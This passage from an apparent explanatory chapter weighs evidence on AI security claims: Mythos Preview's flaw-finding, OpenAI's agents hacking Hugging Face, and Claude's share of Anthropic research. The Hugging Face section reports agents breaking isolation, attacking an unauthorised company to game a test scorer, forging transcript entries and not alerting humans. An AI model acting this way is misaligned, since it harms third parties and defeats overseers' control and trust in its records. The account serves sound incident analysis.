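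Fort had given the models a lot of help. He showed them only the function that contained the flaw, with some explanation of what it did. For FreeBSD, he told them that a particular value came from the network, where an attacker could control it. For OpenBSD, he suggested that they consider what happens when certain numbers grow too large and wrap around, which is the cause of the flaw. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a whole program and asked it to find a security problem. A model that can recognise a flaw in a single function, with a hint, may be unable to find the same flaw in a whole program.

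Fort listed these limitations himself, and called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He argued that the comparison was still fair because a well-designed system would narrow the search before consulting a model. That may be right, but the experiment did not test it, because Fort narrowed the search by hand.

The test had another weakness, which a reader named Chase Brower noticed. He gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the flawed and repaired versions through seven models, and added the results to his article two days after Anthropic's announcement:

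| Model | Flaw reported in flawed code | Flaw reported in repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| All runs | 20 of 20 | 13 of 19 |

The right-hand column changes the meaning of "eight out of eight", because three of the models reported a flaw every time, whether or not there was one. Their reports had a likelihood ratio of 1, so they were no evidence of a flaw. Across all the runs the ratio was 1 divided by 13/19, or about 1.5. If the models raised false alarms this often in ordinary code, a program with 10,000 functions and 10 real flaws would produce about 6,800 false reports and 10 true ones. The rate in ordinary code may well be lower, since Fort's prompt encouraged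 the models to look for problems and the repaired function closely resembled the flawed one. Only GPT-OSS-120b could reliably tell the two versions apart.

Fort asked the models how they would get around a limit that had made the FreeBSD attack difficult, but he did not have them build an exploit. None arrived at Mythos Preview's solution, though several suggested others, which he did not test. He wrote that this step is where Mythos Preview's ability "genuinely separates" from the rest. His article therefore gives little support for disputing the second claim.

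AISLE had a commercial reason to reach its conclusion. It builds systems that can use any company's models, and Fort's main argument was that the system matters more than the model. His argument therefore warrants the same scepticism as Anthropic's praise of its own product. But AISLE published the full transcripts of its tests, so outsiders could examine them in a way that wasn't possible for most of Anthropic's.

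Fort also had better evidence against the third claim than the experiment that made his article famous. Since the middle of 2025, AISLE had been using models from several developers to find unknown flaws, without anyone giving its system the faulty function beforehand. It counted more than 180 flaws that others had validated, in over 30 projects. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, supports part of this record. In the months before he received a report from Mythos Preview, tools from AISLE and two other companies had led to between 200 and 300 repairs in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more confirmed security flaws. Mythos Preview was plainly not the only AI system that could find unknown flaws, though this leaves open how much better it was at finding them.

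### One flaw in curl

Stenberg's test became almost as popular with sceptics as Fort's. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he signed up for access to the model but never received it. Someone with access ran the scan and sent him a report on 6 May. It covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities.

The AI itself had labelled the five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Stenberg and his colleagues spent some hours reviewing them and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". He said he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced,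 problems than earlier tools had.

This is an excellent check on the word "confirmed". The people who judged the findings knew the code better than anyone, had no stake in Anthropic's success, and would have had to fix whatever they accepted. Stenberg later published the full report. Readers who had taken a model's description of its own findings at face value could see that four in five had not survived review.

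It is weaker evidence about how Mythos Preview compares with other models. Stenberg says few projects do more for security than curl. Its developers have rewritten the average line about four times and test the code constantly, and the other AI tools had already found the easier flaws. The Mythos report itself stated that finding anything in the most heavily used parts was unlikely. Stenberg acknowledged that curl was just one collection of code and that the model might be much better on others.

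How much a scan's result should change a reader's mind depends on which program was scanned. Suppose a reader thinks Mythos Preview is equally likely to be far better than its predecessors or about the same. Suppose also that a scan of a heavily audited program would find at most one real flaw 40 per cent of the time if the model were far better, and 80 per cent of the time if it were about the same. After such a result, the reader's credence that the model is far better would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. If few people had ever checked the program, the same result might have a probability of only 5 per cent for a far better model and 40 per cent for a similar one, and the credence would fall from 50 to 11 per cent. Sceptics who cited curl as decisive were treating it as a program that few people had checked.

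Defenders of the model can also give too much weight to curl's reputation. The project had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November. Unless nearly all of them were found before May or introduced after it, Mythos Preview missed some that were already in the code. The scan was also a single attempt by an unnamed person, and someone who knew curl might have got better results from the model. A proper comparison would require running several models on the same version of curl, with the same budget and instructions.

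### Forty-five more reports

Curl got a larger batch of findings in November, this time from a service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. The email was headed "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Anthropic's analysis rated one of them medium and 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
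| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the repair that the AI proposed would have created the very flaw that it warned about.

Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, so these figures are not a test of Mythos Preview. They show how much a success rate depends on what counts as success. 11 per cent of the reports described a security flaw, but 91 per cent described a real problem in the code. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but called far too many things vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity flaw, which would have lowered the 11 per cent. A supporter or critic of Anthropic could mislead readers by accurately quoting only one of these percentages.

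### Firefox and the growing count

Mozilla's experience was very different from Stenberg's. It used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox and fixed 271 of them in one release, Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla normally keeps such bug reports private for several months, but because of the public interest it opened 12 early, including one on a 20-year-old flaw. Outsiders could read those 12, though Mozilla chose which ones to open.

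Mozilla used the model and had no obvious reason to inflate the count, since every flaw it accepted meant work for its staff. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws of all kinds, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. This strongly supports the first claim. Experts had searched this program for years, as they had curl, so it is harder to attribute the curl result to careful maintenance alone.

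Supporters of the third claim often compared the 271 flaws with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* put the increase at more than twelvefold. But Mozilla had changed its method as well as its model. The earlier reports came from Anthropic. Mozilla then built its own software to direct models to particular files, have them test suspected flaws by running the code, and discard duplicates. It credited the improvement to both this software and better models, and said it had already found an impressive number of flaws using the software with Opus 4.6. It is unknown how much of the twelvefold increase is due to Mythos Preview.

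A high-severity rating also doesn't show that an attack would succeed. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program crashes and assumes, without testing this, that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over Firefox. The logs also recorded many attempts by the models to get through a barrier that Mozilla had strengthened some years before, and all of them failed. The 271 flaws are therefore weak evidence for the second claim.

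In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. He was much less satisfied with Anthropic's account of its wider search.

Anthropic reported on that search on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the model had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real, but rated only 62.4 per cent high or critical. Agreement had been closer in the April sample of 198. The two samples are not strictly comparable, since the later one contained only flaws that the model had rated high or critical, but the later results were still a reason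 to lower the April projection. Anthropic lowered its own, and now projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would prove serious.

Maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written in June, Schneier called this "weird" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. The low number was a poor reason to doubt the flaws, because even real ones would often have been unrepaired by then. Anthropic was still inside the 90 days that the industry customarily allows for repairs, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Schneier's complaint about the missing details was stronger, because nobody outside the company could examine how it had arrived at its totals.

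The figures had grown considerably by 2 November, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps of its disclosures:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The dashboard covers all of Anthropic's models, so it cannot show what Mythos Preview found. The firms' 94 per cent approval rate cannot be applied to the 31,590 possible flaws they have not reviewed, because Anthropic sends them the ones that look most serious first. Maintainers received reports of 3,225 flaws that had no outside review. The firms also count a bug as real even if maintainers would not think it worth fixing, which is one reason their rate is so far above curl's 11 per cent.

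Anthropic recommends the number of repairs as the more reliable measure. Maintainers have to be convinced before they change their code, and 629 repairs across many projects are hard to explain unless the models find many real flaws. This answers most of the questions a doubter could reasonably have asked about the first claim in April, though it does not confirm every "high-severity" label in the original announcement.

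### Whether release would have been dangerous

None of these checks tested the fourth claim directly. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards, so nobody could observe what criminals would have done with it. The lack of a disaster is therefore not evidence for either side, as with Amodei's forecast about biological weapons.

AISI's results suggest that an attacker could have used Claude Mythos Preview against poorly defended networks, of which there are many. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. If that is typical, the model would help people who previously could not carry out attacks. No outsider has published a controlled trial comparing novices with and without the model, like the trials on biological weapons.

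GPT-5.5's results suggest that withholding one model could give defenders only limited time. Anthropic itself expected other companies to have similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then. The delay had a clearer purpose than GPT-2's because Mozilla and others had particular flaws to repair before attackers could find them.

Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevented and how much it caused. The 629 repairs are about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. If the delay averted the same share of a possible loss of 1,000 units, it would have prevented about 120 units of harm. A delay that caused 2 units of harm would then be worthwhile if the probability of that loss was above about 1.7 per cent. If keeping a generally useful model from the public caused 50 units of harm, the probability would have to be above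 42 per cent. Anthropic has published neither a probability nor an estimate of the harm caused by the delay, so a reader can accept all the findings of the outside checks and still be unsure whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model.

The company still restricts access. In October it announced an expanded programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions on hacking. This gives outsiders no new information about how dangerous the models are.

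### Newport's rule

In April, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent can verify them. He was responding to a New York Times column by Thomas Friedman, who had taken the announcement as a sign that superintelligent AI was arriving early, at least in this area. Newport's caution was sensible by comparison, and a reader who followed his rule would have been right to wait for evidence on whether other models could match Mythos Preview and whether its release would be dangerous.

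The rule did worse on the claim that the model finds unknown flaws. Anthropic had already reported more than 500 such flaws found with Opus 4.6, so it was likely that a newer model could find them too. Newport cited this precedent to conclude that Mythos Preview's ability was nothing new, but it made Anthropic's claim more credible as well as making Friedman's astonishment less reasonable. A reader who therefore began at 50 per cent and gave the company's word the modest likelihood ratio of 3 used in earlier examples would have reached 75 per cent on the first day. A reader who discounted the announcement almost entirely would have stayed near 50 per cent, which was too low given the later evidence from Mozilla and other maintainers.

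Newport did not keep to his own rule, either. Based on the early outside tests, he suggested that Anthropic might simply have adjusted Opus 4.6 to raise its scores on a few benchmarks. By Truzzi's standard, that rival explanation needed evidence. He cited a hacking test on which the score had risen from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent, which he called incremental progress. By the same figures, the share of failed tasks had halved, from about 33 to 17 per cent. Mythos Preview then clearly outperformed Opus 4.6 in AISI's long simulation, which Anthropic had not designed.

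Newport was also less demanding of the critics than of Anthropic. He reported that the head of Hugging Face, the AI company, had described tests in which small models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis, and then presented Fort's experiment as another, similar finding. They were the same experiment, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Newport's article also didn't mention the hints that Fort had given the models. He did cite a sound objection from the researcher Philo Groves, that the Firefox exploits required certain protections to be switched off. Anthropic's own footnote confirms this.

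Newport's rule would work better if it applied to everyone with something to sell or an argument to win, and if the discount varied with the claim. On 7 April, the repaired flaws deserved almost no discount because anyone competent could check them. The thousands of unpublished flaws deserved a moderate one. The fourth claim deserved a large discount because it depended on guesses about attackers and rival companies as well as on the model. Fort's result also deserved a discount until Brower tried the repaired code. He needed no privileged access, and his test revealed more about the experiment than most of the articles that cited it.

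Anthropic and AISI both advised organisations to install security updates promptly, and Stenberg and Fort both urged developers to scan their code with the AI tools already available. These precautions took little effort and made sense without waiting for more evidence about the model, even for someone who thought Mythos Preview was no better than its rivals.

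## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview concerned what the model could do if people misused it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into another company during a test, without anyone telling them to. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and the victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Readers had reason to be careful if they remembered Colonel Hamilton's story of an AI drone that supposedly attacked the wrong target in a test. Hamilton was the only witness to his story, but Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators all published accounts of this attack within about six weeks of it, and the accounts agreed on the main events.

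### What the victim reported on 16 July

The agents attacked between 9 and 13 July. Outsiders first heard of the attack on 16 July, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords that its services use. It described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It had found more than 17,000 events in its logs, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

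A reader had good reason that day to believe that someone had broken into Hugging Face. Admitting a breach damages trust in a company that stores other people's data, and inventing one and reporting it to the police would be reckless. There was less reason to believe that no human had steered the attack. Hugging Face had inferred this from logs that outsiders could not see, and it was a less embarrassing explanation for the company than a break-in by an ordinary thief. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face advised others to keep a model they could run themselves. This advice suited its business, since it hosts many such models.

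Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely downloadable one without rules. Both guesses were wrong, as were readers who went further and blamed criminals or a foreign government. Readers who accepted that the break-in had happened but drew no conclusion about the culprit had judged the evidence well.

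### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Like everyone else, OpenAI did not initially know that its own agents were responsible. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and asked whether the intruder had taken any of its data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems, which it did not at first connect with the news of the attack.

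On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the story. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account while tracing its intruder.

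Credentials of this kind are usually long strings that nobody could guess, so two companies investigating separately would be very unlikely to find the same ones unless they were looking at the same attack. This match is the best single piece of evidence in the case because Hugging Face did its part of the investigation before it knew what OpenAI would find.

The public knew none of this on 20 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that day, could report only Hugging Face's account. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had carried out the attack.

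### Statements against interest

American federal courts normally exclude what an absent person said outside court, but they may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In Williamson v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court held that this exception covers only the damaging parts of a confession, not the self-serving remarks around them. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs corroboration.

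OpenAI's announcement was obviously damaging, since the company admitted that its systems had broken into another firm's servers. But OpenAI (2026) also called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and mentioned that one of the models was "even more capable" than its best public one. A reader who had accepted Serazio's argument that alarm sells could fairly wonder whether OpenAI was admitting a failure or advertising its models.

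OpenAI's account can be both a confession and a boast, which is why the court's distinction is useful. Boasting explains some of OpenAI's wording, but not how Hugging Face's cancelled credentials came to be in OpenAI's files. OpenAI also had little choice about confessing, because Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server and silence would have risked exposure. OpenAI therefore deserves less credit for honesty, but the pressure to confess does not make its confession less likely to be true.

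The self-serving parts of OpenAI's statements have held up less well. On 21 July it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the alarm on 19 July, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. OpenAI's August report added that on 27 June responders had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and that staff had advised there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed chances. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that a relative of its next model, Astra, had been involved in a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Neither of the July statements was false, but both made OpenAI look better than the full record does.

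The admission about 27 June is more credible than the announcement of 21 July because it makes OpenAI look careless without making its models look more impressive. The advertising theory doesn't explain why OpenAI would make such an admission.

### When withholding belief stopped being reasonable

Suppose that after Hugging Face's disclosure a reader thought there was a 1 per cent chance that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and that OpenAI would admit it half the time if they were. The strength of the admission as evidence then depends on how likely OpenAI would have been to confess to an attack its agents had not carried out.

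Hugging Face published its own technical timeline in late July. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker and attributed them to OpenAI's agent, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. If Hugging Face would support a true account 90 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time, its support has a likelihood ratio of 18. The outside investigators' report of 26 August gets a ratio of 5, rather than the 20 used for independent checks in earlier examples, because the investigators worked from OpenAI's records. These probabilities and ratios are illustrative.

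| Chance that OpenAI would confess falsely | After OpenAI's admission (21 July) | After Hugging Face's timeline (late July) | After the outside report (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 34% | 90% | 98% |
| 5% | 9% | 65% | 90% |

The bottom row is for a very suspicious reader, who thinks a company would falsely confess to a break-in one time in 20 for publicity. Even that reader should have been fairly confident by the end of August. The German commentary that cited GPT-2 as grounds for doubting OpenAI's story was defensible on the day of the announcement. It was much harder to defend about a week later, because a publicity stunt would then have required Hugging Face to take part.

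By then Hugging Face was investigating the attack jointly with OpenAI, which had contributed to the timeline and given Hugging Face special access to its models. These ties are a reason to give less weight to what Hugging Face inferred about the agents' aims. They matter less for the break-in itself, which Hugging Face had reported five days before OpenAI admitted anything.

### What the outside investigators could check

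OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood works on keeping such systems under control. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood's analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's report was 37. Both were published on 26 August.

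METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The number of messages comes from a fairly direct count, but the figure of 700 is less certain because the investigators had an AI model read the records and decide which agents had taken part.

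Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied every record, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, apart from the removals identified in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

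The investigators checked whether the records they received were complete. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. They picked messages at random from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. Given the sample size, the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent, which would still leave only a small gap.

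This check compared one set of OpenAI's records with another, so it could not have revealed anything missing from both. Reassuringly, the transcripts also fit evidence from outside the company. They show agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it shut them out.

Some agents had also learned to falsify entries in their own transcripts, and the investigators found such entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All were small and obvious trials, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to spot. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR reported that the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

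METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it also acknowledged that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators. Researchers who study AI's dangers for a living may have the opposite bias, as Goldman's worry about whole fields suggests. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating American plane crashes. The programmes that later gave assessors longer access to AI companies address only part of that complaint.

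The dependence on OpenAI matters most where OpenAI would gain from an omission. OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating the number of agents that misbehaved, so METR's totals are fairly safe from that bias. Readers have more reason to be cautious about what the investigators did not find, such as serious attempts to deceive people, and about what OpenAI placed outside their remit, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

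### The disagreement about motive

The three accounts differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking, ExploitGym, which measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. METR concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

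"Wanted" here refers to the aims that agents stated in their written reasoning. METR's AI analysts sorted 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When they had to choose a main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail and warned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

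Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarised one reason to favour METR's view. The agents had devised a universal way to cheat within four hours, long before the attack, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to evade this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

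The disagreement makes the shared findings more credible. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and investigators who were only repeating what OpenAI told them would also have repeated its explanation of the motive. Readers can be confident that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but not about which method of cheating mattered more to them.

### Loss of control, or a test carried too far

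Many people who accept that the attack happened disagree about what it means. Some describe it as a loss of control. Others reply that the models did what OpenAI asked, since it had told them to hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking.

Fortune (2026) came close to the second view on 29 July, writing that the models were just completing a task and may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira was describing how cautiously the intruder had behaved, which he could judge from the logs. Fortune's claim about what the models had considered needed evidence of their reasoning, which no outsider had yet published.

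METR's report contradicts that claim. The instructions allowed each agent to attack only an assigned target, using one specified flaw. Agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged the limit and carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for such remarks, so it cannot say exactly how common they were. But it found no agent that had decided the attack was a legitimate part of the test.

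The test still explains much of the attack. Some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It therefore described the attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

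OpenAI's own report casts some doubt on how rare such behaviour was. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another and seeking forbidden internet access while working on tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. These tasks were also impossible as set, but they were not hacking tests. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a system pursue what its developers intend) as of security. This conclusion goes against OpenAI's interest, because a company can close a security hole more easily than it can remove a tendency its models have learned.

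The disabled safeguards matter mainly for predicting what would happen outside the laboratory. METR thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the instructions and software its customers use. OpenAI designed and ran that experiment after the attack, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. If the reduction applied evenly, it would still leave about 7 attackers out of 700, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

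Whether OpenAI lost control depends on what the phrase means, but by any ordinary standard it was not in control of its agents during the attack. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate spent days attacking Hugging Face, which it had not authorised them to access. Hugging Face stopped them, and OpenAI learned of its own part a week later. The agents also did not report one another. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

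The phrase can also suggest a system that pursues its own aims and resists people's efforts to stop it. The evidence for that is much weaker. The agents directed their deception mostly at automatic checks, and METR found only a few weak signs that they tried to hide from people. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged it malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, and neither report describes any resistance to the shutdown.

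Some of the evidence doesn't fit either reading well. Agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, to gain information for the others, and METR found many that described this in their reasoning as helping their peers. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done this. OpenAI's training in teamwork may explain it, but METR could not investigate that, and OpenAI's explanation is so far the only one based on the training records. A reader can be sure that the attack happened and that the agents exceeded their instructions, and still withhold judgment on how likely such agents are to do worse.

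### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents. The complaint is one side's account and does not prove its allegations. Both sides have an interest in the count, since a higher number helps California's case and a lower one helps OpenAI's.

There were undoubtedly other incidents. OpenAI has itself described the activity in May and June and the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July. On 28 July it acknowledged that models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all major AI companies. This makes dozens of incidents at OpenAI plausible, but it does not confirm the state's list.

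The number also depends on how one counts, since the attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or, if each agent is counted separately, about 700. In July, before the lawsuit, OpenAI said it had identified nothing else of comparable severity or scale. That statement and the figure of 80 could both be true if most of the alleged incidents were minor. If OpenAI admits to any of them in court, the admission will deserve trust because it goes against the company's interest. Readers will need to see the records to judge the incidents it denies.

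## How much AI research AI does, and the outside assessors let in to check

Outsiders could compare two companies' accounts of July's attack because Hugging Face had its own logs, but for many claims about AI development, only the developer has records. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure interested people worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little or no human help, but nobody outside Anthropic could check it.

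### What "leads" means

Anthropic rated its work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic rated none of its work at AL5.

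"Leads" therefore does not cover deciding what to work on. A laboratory could have all its work at AL4 even if people chose every research question and supervised every answer.

Anthropic also put more than 90 per cent of its work at AL3 or above. That includes the 26 per cent that Claude led, so Claude collaborated on roughly another 64 per cent.

### Claude as the examiner

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard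 method exists.

A modest bias in the graders could change the result a great deal, because most of the work is just one level below AL4. Suppose Claude led 10 per cent of the work and collaborated on 80 per cent. If graders mistook one in five of the collaborative tasks for ones Claude led, they would add 16 points and report 26 per cent.

February's figure may count against this explanation. If Claude was already collaborating on half the work that month, equally lenient graders would have reported at least 10 per cent, but they reported less than 1 per cent. However, if little work had reached AL3 by then, the graders would have had few chances to make the mistake.

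Human graders could settle the matter by marking a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing Claude's marks. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 10 per cent from 26. They would need to read Anthropic's internal records.

### From share to speed

AI's share of the work can rise without the work going any faster, so the figure does not by itself show a speed-up. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it "the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models". Suppose a laboratory's staff finish 100 tasks a month in both February and August, but by August Claude also leads 35 a month that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Claude's share has risen from nothing to 26 per cent, but the laboratory's main projects will finish no sooner.

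Even when Claude takes over work that people used to do, the remaining human work limits the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

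overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If p is 26 per cent and Claude does those tasks instantly, the whole process is only 1.35 times as fast as before.

Work at AL3 may get faster too. The table treats Anthropic's percentages as shares of the original working time, with 26 per cent led by Claude, 64 per cent collaborative and 10 per cent unchanged. The speeds are illustrative.

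| Speed of the work Claude leads | Speed of the collaborative work | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1× | 1.2× |
| 10× | 1× | 1.3× |
| 3× | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| 10× | 2× | 2.2× |

All four rows fit Anthropic's announcement equally well. A slowdown would also fit, if staff spent longer checking Claude's work than it would have taken them to do it themselves. And finishing tasks sooner does not guarantee better models, since researchers may still have to wait for computing power or may run out of good ideas.

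The rise to 26 per cent is still some evidence of faster research. AI could hardly double a laboratory's speed while doing almost none of its work, so if its share had stayed below 1 per cent, there would have been good reason to dismiss the idea.

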